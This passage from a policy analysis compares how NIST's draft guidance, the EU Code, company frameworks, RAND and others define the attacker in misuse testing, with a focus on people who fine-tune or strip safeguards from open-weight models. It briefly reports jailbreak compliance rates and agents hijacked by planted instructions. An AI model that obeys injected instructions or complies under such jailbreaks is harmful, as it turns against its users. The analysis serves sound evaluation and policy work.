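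Both drafts accept that testers may put in less effort than a real attacker would. The January draft asks developers to "account for that gap" when they interpret the results. The EU Code instead requires testers to at least match the attacker's elicitation. NIST's approach is more realistic about small developers, and about attackers such as states, whose methods outsiders can't copy. It is also easier for a developer to satisfy by adding a sentence of caution to the results. If a developer spends two weeks and $20,000 on a test and assumes an attacker with a year and $1 million, NIST expects it to allow for the difference but gives no formula for doing so.

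In the appendix on hacking, NIST says developers can form "evidence-based hypotheses" about how much better a model will perform once outsiders have had time to work on it. It suggests a larger estimate for a model that differs greatly from earlier ones, because existing supporting software may not suit it. The draft also recommends a margin of safety, which can cover the extra time, resources and knowledge that attackers have. The developer chooses the size of this margin, as under the EU Code.

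The appendix also connects test settings to the attacker's circumstances. Testers can record or control the cost of running the model, to approximate what an attacker would pay. They should also consider how often the attacker can fail. Someone debugging an attack on their own computer can fail more often than someone attacking a closely monitored network, so Meta's limit of ten attempts suits only the second case.

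### Matching people to the profile

For uplift studies, which involve human participants, NIST says the participants' expertise should match the threat profile. It recommends measuring their skill with a preliminary test instead of relying on self-reports. Such a test would address one weakness of defining attackers by their education, as Microsoft and Anthropic do.

The length of a study that simulates malicious use should reflect the attacker's time limits. If testers compress weeks of work into hours, they should reduce the task to fit. They can also compare individuals with teams of two or three. They should look closely at the best participants, because a few people who improve enormously may be dangerous even if the average gain is small. This matters especially for released weights, because when thousands of people can use a model, the most successful one percent may be a sizeable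 group.

The advice on uplift studies doesn't include giving novices a copy of the model that a skilled person has modified. NIST separately suggests testing the model without its safeguards. A developer could, on its own initiative, combine the two recommendations to get a faithful test of a novice using a model stripped of its safeguards.

Under both drafts, developers should compare their red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or by splitting a hard task into parts. The developer should also consider every level of access an attacker might have, from sending requests to holding the model's code and parameters. This is where the January draft most clearly still covers an attacker who has the weights. Comparing the red team with an attacker works only if the developer has written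 down the attacker's resources, so the attributes in the biological appendix matter more than their position at the back suggests.

### What the drafts say about released weights

In its July draft, NIST warned that sharing weights can greatly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. In its January draft, NIST added that options to roll back a model or prevent further sharing and modification are "severely limited" once its weights are widely available. It suggests offering the model through the developer's own servers first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. This advice is useful, but such a trial shows little about what people will do once they can retrain the model in private.

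The January draft also recommends working with hosting sites to deal with copies "intended to increase misuse". That phrase describes at least some of the stripped models on Hugging Face, and the recommendation is one of the few official references to people who alter a model for others. It appears in a list of safeguards, not in the instructions for writing threat profiles.

In the biological appendix, NIST mostly assumes that an attacker gets the weights by stealing them. It lists the "potential for model weight exfiltration" among an actor's abilities. It also warns that filtering dangerous material out of the training data has limits, because an attacker who steals the weights could train the model on that material. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could do the same, but the appendix doesn't mention them. It also says that basic restrictions and identity checks can manage many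 of these risks by keeping out unsophisticated people, but this applies only while the developer runs the model.

Several changes between the drafts affect how tightly the description of the attacker binds the developer.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat profile | Capability, actor and malicious task | Actor, full chain of tasks, the model's part in each, and the harm |
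| Attacker's access in capability tests | The weights and other tools | Not specified |
| Effort in capability tests | "Reasonably optimized" | "Maximize", with fine-tuning as one means |
| Unacceptable risk | A threshold for each threat profile | Safeguards matched to capabilities, within the developer's own risk tolerance |
| How long red-team results last | The developer defines a period | The developer considers what may become public |
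| Release | Only where the developer adequately manages misuse risk | If it can't, the developer decides whether to modify or delay the release |

Removing the time period made the guidance less useful for open-weight models. The July draft required a developer to define how long its red-team results were meant to apply and to assume that attackers would learn of any method published in that time. Open weights cannot be recalled, so an honest developer would have answered "indefinitely" and then found it hard to rely on a two-week test. The threshold for each attacker profile was also valuable, because it made the developer state how much risk from each kind of attacker it would accept.

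### The comments on open models

NIST says it updated the guidance to support its "proportional application to and usefulness for open model developers". Commenters with different concerns had asked for something similar. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, objected that the July draft didn't fully account for differences between models, such as openness.

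In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and other researchers linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, also recommended that NIST treat developers of open models differently. They wanted developers' duties in general to depend on the risks and benefits each developer produces and its ability to bear the cost, with more extensive practices for the most capable models and lighter ones for the rest. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, and thought few, if any, posed serious risks at the time.

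Treating open-weight developers "differently" might mean giving them lighter duties, because outsiders can study their models and because they often have less money. It might also mean requiring a stricter test before release, since they can't correct a mistake afterwards. NIST could do both by relaxing the paperwork and monitoring, much of which is impossible for published weights, while requiring tests against a stronger simulated attacker who modifies the model. The January draft relaxed the guidance considerably but didn't add that requirement.

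Schuett and colleagues also argued against deciding on a release by comparing estimates of risk with risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm. They preferred a broader notion that includes capability thresholds. The January draft moved in this direction by dropping the risk threshold for each profile and matching safeguards to capabilities instead. Their reasoning is sound on measurement, because nobody can estimate the probability of a biological attack with much precision. The drawback is that developers using a capability threshold don't have to state how many attackers they expect or how determined those attackers are, as they would when estimating risk.

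The AI Alliance, an industry and research group founded by Meta and IBM, among others, to promote open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the January draft. The claim is consistent with NIST's emphasis on open developers, but the group has an interest in claiming influence, and NIST doesn't say which groups prompted which changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American digital-rights organisation, welcomed the clearer statement of what the guidance does not cover, such as bias and unlawful discrimination.

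### Marginal risk in the NTIA report

The January draft applies only to the "additional or novel" misuse risk that a model introduces. NIST bases this limit on a report by another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open weights compared with closed models and other existing technologies. It concluded that the evidence did not then justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor risks and be ready to act if they grew.

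Under NIST's slightly different baseline, a developer should account for the alternatives "already available to threat actors", including existing models. This measures the effect of adding one more model to what attackers have, whereas the NTIA's comparison with closed models isolates the effect of publishing weights. A company that published the weights of a closed model it already sold could therefore report no added risk by applying NIST's baseline carelessly, much as it might with a safe reference model under the EU Code. The NTIA's comparison would reveal the difference between the closed and open versions.

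The baseline also depends on the attacker. NIST points out that some actors are already likely to succeed without the model, so it adds little to the danger they pose. A state laboratory may gain almost nothing from a model that would greatly improve a lone amateur's chances. A developer that profiled only the state laboratory could therefore report a low marginal risk because it chose too strong an attacker, whereas the usual concern elsewhere in this field is that the attacker is too weak.

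In NIST's hacking example, a model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. Other things being equal, harm rises by 25 percent over the baseline, and that increase is the marginal risk. NIST cautions that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple, because easier attacks may attract more attackers, or the remaining targets may be harder to break into.

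The calculation assumes a fixed group of attackers, but publishing weights can enlarge the group, an effect NIST calls "accessibility". If stripped copies of a model increased the number of attackers by half, and the new attackers were as active as the existing ones, the total would be 1.5 × 1.25, or nearly 1.9 times the baseline. The number of people a release reaches may therefore matter more than how much it helps each of them.

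### The US Center's own evaluations

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own evaluation of three open-weight DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

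Each result implies an attacker. The jailbreaking test simulates a user who can find and copy a known trick, which takes very little skill. The agent test simulates an outsider who plants instructions where someone else's AI agent will read them. This outsider is neither the modifier nor the uplifted actor, because the victim is the person using the model.

Both results come from unaltered weights, so even a much lower jailbreaking figure would have shown little about the danger from people who modify the model. The figure is more informative for a business that wants to run the model unmodified and prevent its customers from abusing it.

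The Center's evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking mainly covered capability and censorship. Capability scores help establish how far an open-weight model trails the leading models, and therefore what baseline a developer should use for marginal risk. They don't measure how much capability a malicious team could add by retraining the model. A government body with its own computers and access to classified expertise is well placed to test that.

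### Britain's principles for safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) is about safeguards, whereas NIST covers the whole management of misuse. It sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet.
2. Describe the safeguards that are supposed to meet them.
3. Collect evidence of whether they are sufficient.
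4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The developer describes the attacker in the requirements, where it states which outcomes it wants to prevent, which threat actors and scenarios it has considered, and what it assumes. The requirements come before the evidence, so a developer that follows the steps in order specifies the attacker before it sees the results. OpenAI's public record on gpt-oss doesn't show that it did this.

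Stating assumptions is especially useful for open weights. For example, a developer might write that its safeguards must stop a novice with $500 and one month, and that it assumes the novice will use the model as released. A reader could object that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already online and that the novice will probably use one of those. Readers would not see this mistake if the developer had written only "novice".

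Developers can therefore state requirements for any model, but the later steps are harder to carry out once the weights are public, because the safeguards that still work are mainly those built into the weights. If a developer reassesses the model after release and finds that one of these safeguards has failed, it can only warn people and improve its next model. An open-weight developer that works through the five steps honestly may find that it can't justify relying on safeguards and must instead show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

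The Institute's advice on open-weight models favours worst-case tests that use adversarial fine-tuning, its term for malicious fine-tuning. NIST's January draft is less direct, treating fine-tuning as one of several ways to raise a score. The Institute's advice works best alongside the safeguard principles, which call for specifying the attacker, whose resources set the limits of the worst case.

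### Who names the attacker

In both countries, the developer chooses which attacker to test against. NIST gives more help with this choice by providing three example actors and a list of attributes, while the British principles place more emphasis on stating the choice and its assumptions at the start.

They also ask the developer to justify different things. NIST asks it to explain how it selected its threat profiles and why they cover enough. The final British step is to establish whether the evidence shows that the safeguards meet the stated requirements. A developer could satisfy that step with strong safeguards against a weak attacker, as long as it was open about the attacker. A developer could easily combine NIST's question, which is better for exposing a convenient choice of attacker, with the British order of work, which is better for preventing a developer from adjusting the attacker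 to fit the results.

NIST also raises the possibility that government agencies might choose the attacker for developers. In the biological appendix, it says agencies can give developers "appropriate threat profiles for evaluation purposes", because they know more about real attackers and past incidents. If several developers received the same profile, their results would be much easier to compare. The public might never see that profile, since NIST advises care in sharing detailed ones, although it considers broad categories of actors and the attributes used to assess them suitable for publication. A budget and a time limit would be more specific than those categories and attributes but less specific than a detailed profile.

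The guidance is voluntary, so a developer can adopt the list of attributes and ignore the request to explain its coverage, or ignore both documents. California's SB 53 gives large developers some reason to consider the guidance, because they must describe how they incorporate national standards into their published frameworks. However, a draft that NIST never finished may not count as a standard.

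## One hypothetical model judged under each text

The model in this section and all of its numbers are invented. Its developer wants to publish the weights, but only if the model stays below 60 points on a test of dangerous knowledge. Testers could get four results, depending on what they do to the model first. The costs cover computing, data and staff.

| What testers do to the model | Cost | Time | Score |
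|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | 35 |
| Remove its refusals | Under $1,000 | Days | 50 |
| Train it on public data | $30,000 | Weeks | 57 |
| Train it on a large scale, with data made by experts | $2 million | Months | 66 |

A developer relies on a score when it treats that score as the highest the relevant attacker could get from the model. It may publish the model if it can rely on the 35, 50 or 57, but not if it has to count the 66. It learns each score only by paying for the test, so it must decide which tests to run without knowing that the most expensive one will put the model over the limit.

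A failing score is also stronger evidence than a passing one. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the example, the score of 66 shows that someone with $2 million can take the model past the limit, while the score of 57 shows only that one team with $30,000 did not.

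### The results each text accepts

| Text | Can the developer rely on 35? | On 50? | On 57? | Must it run the test that gives 66? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No | Very hard to defend | Yes, if its scenario describes an attacker with a modest budget | Only if its scenario includes a well-funded team |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Hard to defend | Yes, if its threat model assumes modest attackers | Yes, if it uses the adversary from the gpt-oss tests |
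| Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" | The label doesn't prevent it | Doubtful | Yes | Only if "medium" includes $2 million |
| Magic's student with $1 million and three months | No | No | Not without a further test | Probably not |
| NIST's January 2025 draft | Very hard to defend | Yes, for an attacker with little money or skill | Yes, for a modestly funded attacker | Only if a threat profile includes a well-funded group |

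Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the developer can't rely on the 35, because the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. It can't rely much on the 50 either. Testers must minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do so. A developer that only removed the refusals would have skipped this obvious and fairly cheap step. The developer can rely on the 57 if its risk scenario describes a small group with modest savings. The AI Office could object that "minimise" means using the expert data too, but the developer could reasonably reply that the Code requires only "adequate" budgets for testers.

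The developer has to choose the attacker for its scenario before it sees the score of 66. The Code requires a signatory's report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. A developer that ran the $2 million test would therefore have to report the score, even if the attacker in its scenario was a hobbyist. This rule prevents developers from hiding results, but it also gives a developer that expects a bad result a reason not to run the test.

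OpenAI's framework excludes the 35 because testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses. It calls for elicitation near "the high end" of what the company expects from attackers, and someone who spends under $1,000 is well below that. Someone who spends $30,000 may or may not qualify, depending on OpenAI's own threat model. The adversary in its gpt-oss paper had a seven-figure computing budget and could collect specialist data, so the hypothetical model fails under that description. But the paper covers only one release, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to use the same description again.

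Google DeepMind's label for the attacker is the least detailed in this comparison. Its weapons threshold, as quoted by METR, covers a model that gives uplift to "low to medium resourced actors". A group with $30,000 clearly fits that label. Someone who funds laboratories could reasonably call a group with $2 million medium resourced, while someone who studies lone extremists could reasonably call it very rich. The label also doesn't describe what the actor can do to the weights, so by itself it doesn't exclude even the 35. METR lists Google DeepMind among seven developers whose policies deal with elicitation, so Google DeepMind's testers would presumably go further, but a developer that copied only the label could stop at the 35.

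A skill label narrows the choice even less. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* distinguishes "high- and low-skill actors", but a highly skilled person may have $30,000 or $2 million. Meta separately promises to train a model for dangerous capability before releasing its weights, which would do more than the labels to exclude the figures 35 and 50.

NIST's draft gives the developer more discretion than any other text that discusses testing in detail. Testers should "maximize" performance, but fine-tuning is only one of several ways to do so. A developer whose threat profile describes a lone actor with limited expertise could rely on the result of 50. Because the draft is voluntary, even relying on the result of 35 would be inconsistent with the guidance but would not violate a binding requirement.

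### Magic's budget calls for a fifth test

Magic's specification is about attacks on infrastructure, so it fits the example only if the test measures knowledge of hacking. It is the only description here under which the developer can't rely on the result of 57. The student it describes has $1 million for computing, more than 30 times the cost of the training on public data. The $2 million test probably goes too far, since it costs twice the student's budget and uses data that an undergraduate couldn't write. None of the four results matches this attacker, so the developer needs another test.

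Microsoft's rule about extrapolating from smaller budgets gives a rough estimate of that test's result. The score rises by 7 points between about $1,000 and $30,000, or roughly 4.7 points for each tenfold increase in spending. If the trend continued, the model would reach 60 at about $130,000 and 64 at $1 million. It would fail against Magic's student, and against many attackers with much smaller budgets than the one who produced the score of 66.

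The trend might not continue. Gains from public data could stop at 58 points, and the expert data could account for the whole jump from there to 66. The estimate gives a developer that stopped at 57 good reason to doubt its result, though it doesn't replace the test.

Magic's text is precise but still leaves room for interpretation. If "compute" means only running the model many times, the student never retrains it, and the relevant score might be closer to 50. METR quotes Magic describing its capability levels as "high-level, illustrative", so the company could argue that it never meant the $1 million as a firm requirement.

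### A novice with a ready-made copy

In the example, the person who alters the model pays for the work. If a team spends $30,000 and 1,000 people download the result, that is $30 per user, and the users pay nothing. A developer that considers only what a novice could afford will choose the score of 35 or 50, even though the novice may already have a copy that scores 57.

It should ask instead how much someone willing to share the copy would spend. A small company or a few committed hobbyists could afford $30,000. Attackers who paid $2 million would probably keep their copy secret, but a business like the biology start-up in METR's example might publish one that cost as much. Excluding the 66 merely because no novice has $2 million would be a mistake.

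The difference between the person who uses a model and the person who pays to train it matters most for Google DeepMind's label, because the "low to medium resourced" actor is the one who receives the uplift. Testers who read the label literally would use the budget of someone who may never pay for any training. Magic's student raises a milder form of the same problem, since the description gives the student money but doesn't mention anyone who could supply a trained model.

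### A safety margin of five points

With a margin of 5 points, the hypothetical model has to score below 55, so its score of 57 fails. With any margin under 3 points, it would pass. The Code requires a margin but doesn't set its size, so the developer could get either result without changing the attacker or the test.

A fixed margin also favors developers that test less. The developer that trained its model on public data fails with 57, while a developer that only removed the refusals from the same model passes with 50 and can publish. To reach 66, the margin would have to be 9 points for the developer that stopped at 57, 16 for the one that stopped at 50 and 31 for the one that tested the model as released.

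The Code partly deals with this by requiring the margin to account for under-elicitation, so a weaker test should carry a larger margin. It also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which could give the margin an empirical basis. If outsiders had typically scored 8 points higher with a developer's earlier open-weight models than the developer did in its own tests, 8 points would be a sensible starting margin for the next model.

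Measurement error is another reason for a margin. Suppose the test has 322 questions, like the virology test VCT, and each answer is either right or wrong. A score of 57 percent then has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is the typical error due to the choice of questions. The model is 3 points from the limit, barely more than one standard error. A 5-point margin covers most of this error but leaves very little for attackers who are stronger than the testers.

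### A rival that reaches 64

Now suppose people can already download another developer's model that scores 64 after the same $2 million treatment. The new model still fails because its score of 66 is over the limit of 60, but it adds only 2 points to what a well-funded attacker could already get. On a 322-question test, a difference that small could easily be chance.

NIST's draft is the most favourable to this argument because it covers only the additional risk from a release and counts existing models in the baseline. The rival makes no difference under OpenAI's threshold, where the baseline is the tools of 2021, or under Google DeepMind's, which METR quotes as using a baseline without generative AI. The EU Code's shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models shouldn't help either, because a model that reaches 64 is over the developer's own limit and so is a poor standard of safety.

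The 2-point figure is meaningful only if both models get the same treatment. A developer that stopped at 57 and compared it with the rival's 64 would find its own model 7 points lower, and could claim the model was less dangerous than what people already had.

### Borrowing a budget from another rule

Since most of the texts don't give the attacker a budget, a developer or regulator might borrow one. The two obvious choices give opposite results. The EU Code describes thieves who spend up to €1 million on an operation. A $2 million training effort is well above that at recent exchange rates, so a developer using this figure could leave out that test's result of 66, rely on the 57 and publish the model. According to the bill's summary, SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible for fine-tuned copies until spending on fine-tuning reached at least $10 million. If that figure is the attacker's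 budget, the $2 million test counts and the model fails.

The €1 million figure is used to set a standard for security against thieves, and the $10 million figure was used to assign legal responsibility in a bill that never became law. Citing either as an official estimate of what a malicious modifier would spend misuses it.

Even the lower figure doesn't really justify the 57. The borrowed budget excludes one failing test, but an attacker with €1 million still has far more than the $30,000 in the developer's test and, on the trend above, would get the model to about 64.

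### Choosing the attacker and choosing the threshold

In the example, whether the model passes depends on the assumed attacker, which determines its score, and on the limit that score is compared with. A rule that fixes only one of these lets the developer pass by choosing the other. If a regulator required every developer to assume a $2 million attacker, this developer could still publish by setting its limit at 70. If the regulator instead fixed the limit at 60, the developer could publish by assuming a $30,000 attacker.

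Some company policies define either the attacker or the limit precisely, but not both. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which makes its limits relatively easy to check, but Zhang found no description of an attacker in its framework. Magic gives its attacker a budget and a deadline, but sets its limit only at "a substantial chance" of success.

The EU Code places tighter controls on how a signatory sets its risk threshold than on how it specifies the attacker. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, justify them in its framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If it later raises its limit from 60 to 70, it must record how and why in a changelog. It has no equivalent duty to log changing the attacker in its scenarios from a well-funded team to a hobbyist, although it must keep track of key decisions in case the Office asks. The controls on the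 threshold are still incomplete, because the signatory needs to confirm the framework only two weeks before release, when it may already know the model's scores.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that tests of dangerous capability should show how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm. It describes each actor as having a partly built ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. On that view, a limit of 60 needs evidence about what people can do with a model that scores 60. The evidence will differ between actors, because a trained virologist needs less help than a novice and may get enough from a model that scores 50.

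The choice of threshold therefore depends mainly on the uplifted actor, and the choice of test on the modifier. A developer that replaces "expert" with "novice" in its threshold may be able to justify a higher limit, but the altered model still scores 66. Assuming a modifier with less money lowers the score the developer has to count, but doesn't make the model any safer for a novice or an expert to have.

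## Proposals to fix attacker tiers before testing

A developer that describes the attacker only after a test can end up describing one that its model happens to withstand. Some recent proposals would have the developer record the attacker's skill, money and time before it knows how the model scored. This practice comes from medical research, where a team that measured ten outcomes in a drug trial could publish only the one that improved. Many teams now register their planned analysis before they see any results, so readers can compare the plan with the published paper.

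Registering a description of the attacker in advance achieves little if the description is as vague as "well-resourced". Developers therefore also need a common scale. Each level on it, or attacker tier, should be defined by things an outsider can check, such as a budget or a number of months.

### RAND's five levels for weight thieves

The best-known attacker scale in AI security describes people who steal model weights. RAND (2024) developed it with security experts so that AI companies and governments could discuss the same attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the scale's five definitions.

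| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
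| 4. Leading state groups | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| 5. Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND then worked out what protection a company would need against attackers at each level. The minimum attacker that the EU Code expects companies to protect their model weights from closely resembles the outside group at RAND's level 3.

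RAND's scale doesn't directly apply to people who modify open-weight models. RAND left out models whose weights are already public, because guarding one copy has no value when anyone can download another. It lists only computing power and the model's architecture as things a thief needs to use stolen weights. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the architecture too, so the scale mostly covers steps that come before a modifier's work begins.

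RAND also made the scale cumulative, so each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since attackers differ in funding, expertise and staff. The simplification is worse for modifiers, because skill at hacking is a poor predictor of skill at retraining models or knowledge of biology.

RAND's Level 3 groups insiders with outside crime groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, although insiders have far less money and far more access. This grouping is useful to a security officer, but a tester couldn't imitate both with one experiment.

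RAND's budgets are useful for specifying attackers who modify models, mainly because they come with a description of what the attacker already has. States can mount an operation for much less than its full cost because they have already built the tools. Existing tools also reduce the cost of training a model, as with the in-house software that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss.

In the later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five levels but applied them to the theft of research ideas instead of weights. They asked experts to rate again which methods each level could use, and added six methods. Researchers could adapt the scale to modification in the same way, by asking machine-learning experts what each level could do to a downloaded model. The ratings would probably cluster at the lower levels, because the study describes fine-tuning as cheap enough for small teams or even individuals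 to strengthen public models. A scale that runs to $1 billion may therefore be too coarse at the low end, where many modifiers are.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes rating attackers on six scales instead of one, so a profile can describe an attacker who is strong in some respects and weak in others. The scales have 29 tiers in total. A complete profile gives one tier on each scale, or a range where the developer is unsure.

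| Attribute | Tiers, from weakest to strongest | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts; runs own models; builds systems around models; alters weights; makes breakthroughs | A vocabulary that analysts use to share information about hackers |
| Domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts; can plan; can work and solve problems alone; has mastery | Research on how people acquire skills that are hard to write down |
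| Organisation | One to 4 people; about 4 to 12; 12 to 30 with defined roles; 30 to 100 under central command; 100 or more | A model of terrorist organisations applied to 254 cases |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources; own purpose-built resources; large permanent facilities | A cybersecurity model that separates owned from borrowed infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more | Reported costs of past attacks |
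| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer | Terrorists' planning times and the length of network intrusions |

Zhang set the money tiers by looking for clusters in what attackers had spent, then checked the boundaries against current prices for computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. The main source is a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For larger sums, Zhang uses the September 11 attacks, which cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million.

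These figures are good evidence of what violent groups have been able to raise, but weaker evidence of what someone would spend on altering a model, since most of the plots involved much simpler weapons. Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million tier, which almost none of the forty groups could have afforded. But Zhang bases that placement on OpenAI's gpt-oss paper, where the seven-figure budget is only an example. A regulator that adopted this tier as the price of malicious fine-tuning would turn one company's assumption into a standard. Smaller fine-tuning runs can cost tens of dollars, so an attack can't be assigned to a tier just because it uses fine-tuning.

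One of the two sources for the time tiers is a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 have usable information on planning time. About 5 percent of those 272 took less than a day to plan, and a fifth took no more than ten days. Zhang gives the quartiles as 20, 95 and 285 days, which would put the middle half of cases between 20 and 285 days, but also gives the range of the middle half as 20 to about 95 days. If the quartiles are right, a quarter of the plots took more than nine months, and Zhang's top tier groups them with plots that took six months.

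For hacking, Zhang uses data from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. That figure depends partly on how alert the victims were, so it is a doubtful guide to the attackers' patience. Zhang accepts that the two sources cover different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies. Neither measures how long someone would work on a downloaded model, which they can do privately, with no network administrator to interrupt them.

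Zhang also explains how a profile should affect a test. Testers might try jailbreaks if the attacker only writes prompts, or fine-tune the model if the attacker can alter its weights. If the attacker already knows how to do part of the task, testers can supply that part, so that the test doesn't fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't need help. To represent an organised group, several testers can divide the work over multiple sessions. Participants also need time to get used to the test environment, because a real attacker would have that time.

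### From profiles to a public registry

Under Zhang's plan, profiles would become part of documents that developers already publish, with an independent body to check them:

1. The developer describes its attackers in its safety framework, using all six attributes.
2. The independent body checks that the descriptions are complete.
3. The developer explains in each model card how its tests reflected the six attributes.
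4. The body checks whether the tests matched the profiles.
5. A public registry records the profiles and results, and shows which tiers nobody has tested.

Zhang compares the checks to audits under ISO 9001, a quality management standard, and the registry to one where economists record their trials. The registry would timestamp each profile before the results were known. The developer could change its profiles later, but that would trigger another check of the framework.

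Under the plan, a model's release triggers the audit of its tests. With an open-weight model, people may have downloaded the weights by then, so the independent body would have to finish its work before the release.

A timestamp is also weaker evidence here than in medicine, because a developer can privately run a quick version of the test, see roughly how the model performs, and then register an attacker that suits the result. Secretly trying out a drug on hundreds of patients is much harder. Auditors could look for such trial runs in the developer's computing records. The developer could also register its attacker before it finishes training, which fits NIST's advice to write threat profiles before training.

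The plan doesn't set a minimum attacker capability, so a developer could register a hobbyist with $500, test the model faithfully against that attacker and pass both checks. Zhang asks developers only to make their disagreements about the threat model visible, not to resolve them. This would still improve on most current frameworks, because readers could see the $500 budget and object to it.

### Trying the tiers on Zhang's own examples

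Zhang's proposal is a master's capstone from June 2026, and nobody appears to have tried its tiers in an evaluation. Zhang, who designed the taxonomy, also assessed it against published criteria for a good classification, such as conciseness and whether its categories overlap. The two worked examples allow a small independent check.

For example, Zhang puts the lone graduate researcher in microbiology in the second technical tier, which is for people who run their own models. But Zhang describes this researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest tier.

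The other example, the criminal group of five, has similar problems. Zhang describes its technical fluency as "intermediate", which is the name of the second tier, but places it in the third. The group also rents its infrastructure, yet Zhang puts it in the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. These may be mistakes in the examples rather than faults in the scale. But if Zhang, who wrote the definitions, can place an actor a tier too high, a company's testers and an outside auditor could easily disagree about where an actor belongs.

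Five attributes have five tiers each and one has four, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. Some are unrealistic, such as an institution of more than 100 people with less than $1,000 and one day to spend, but thousands of plausible ones remain. Two developers who choose freely will rarely choose the same profile, which makes comparison harder.

Two developers who register different attacker profiles can rank their tests if one attacker is at least as strong as the other on every attribute. Zhang's examples don't meet that condition, because the criminal group has more technical skill, organisation, infrastructure and money, while the researcher has more knowledge and time. Developers who registered these two profiles would have described their attackers clearly but couldn't say whose test was more demanding. Requiring every developer to test against a short list of standard profiles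 would solve this, and developers could add others for their own models.

The more serious gap for open-weight models is that neither example profile reaches the fourth technical tier, where attackers alter weights. Testers who matched their methods to these profiles would have no reason to run a fine-tuning test. Skipping that test would be a mistake if someone else had altered the model and shared the copy. The developer could fix this by adding a profile for the person who alters the model, but the taxonomy doesn't prompt the developer to do so because it has no attribute for the attacker's aim.

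The tiers are also wide. A single money tier covers budgets from $50,000 to $1 million. In the previous section's invented example, the trend took the model over its limit at about $130,000, so the developer could decide whether the model passed by choosing a budget within that tier. A registered profile should include the actual budget as well as the tier.

### STREAM and other reporting standards

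*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting how well models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers the attacker briefly and the interpretation of scores in more detail. It has 28 criteria, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

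At a minimum, a report must state the type of actor each test concerns, the kind of misuse, and the AI abilities that would enable it. The standard's example answer goes further by describing a small group with about $15,000 in resources, whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree. That would be more informative than most of the descriptions Zhang found in company frameworks, although it doesn't say how much time the group has or mention anyone who might alter the model for them. The $15,000 figure appears only in the example, so a developer could meet the minimum with a much vaguer description.

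For full credit, the developer must also give the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability or its absence, and state whether it chose them before or after the test. A separate criterion covers what evidence would disprove the report's conclusions and whether the developer registered this in advance. In the model answer, the developer has registered that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability.

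Zhang would have developers register the attacker, while STREAM encourages them to register the score limit. A developer that did both could no longer change one to make up for the other. However, STREAM judges only the quality of the report. A developer can still get full credit for admitting that it chose its limit after seeing the results, and a report on a badly designed test can satisfy every criterion.

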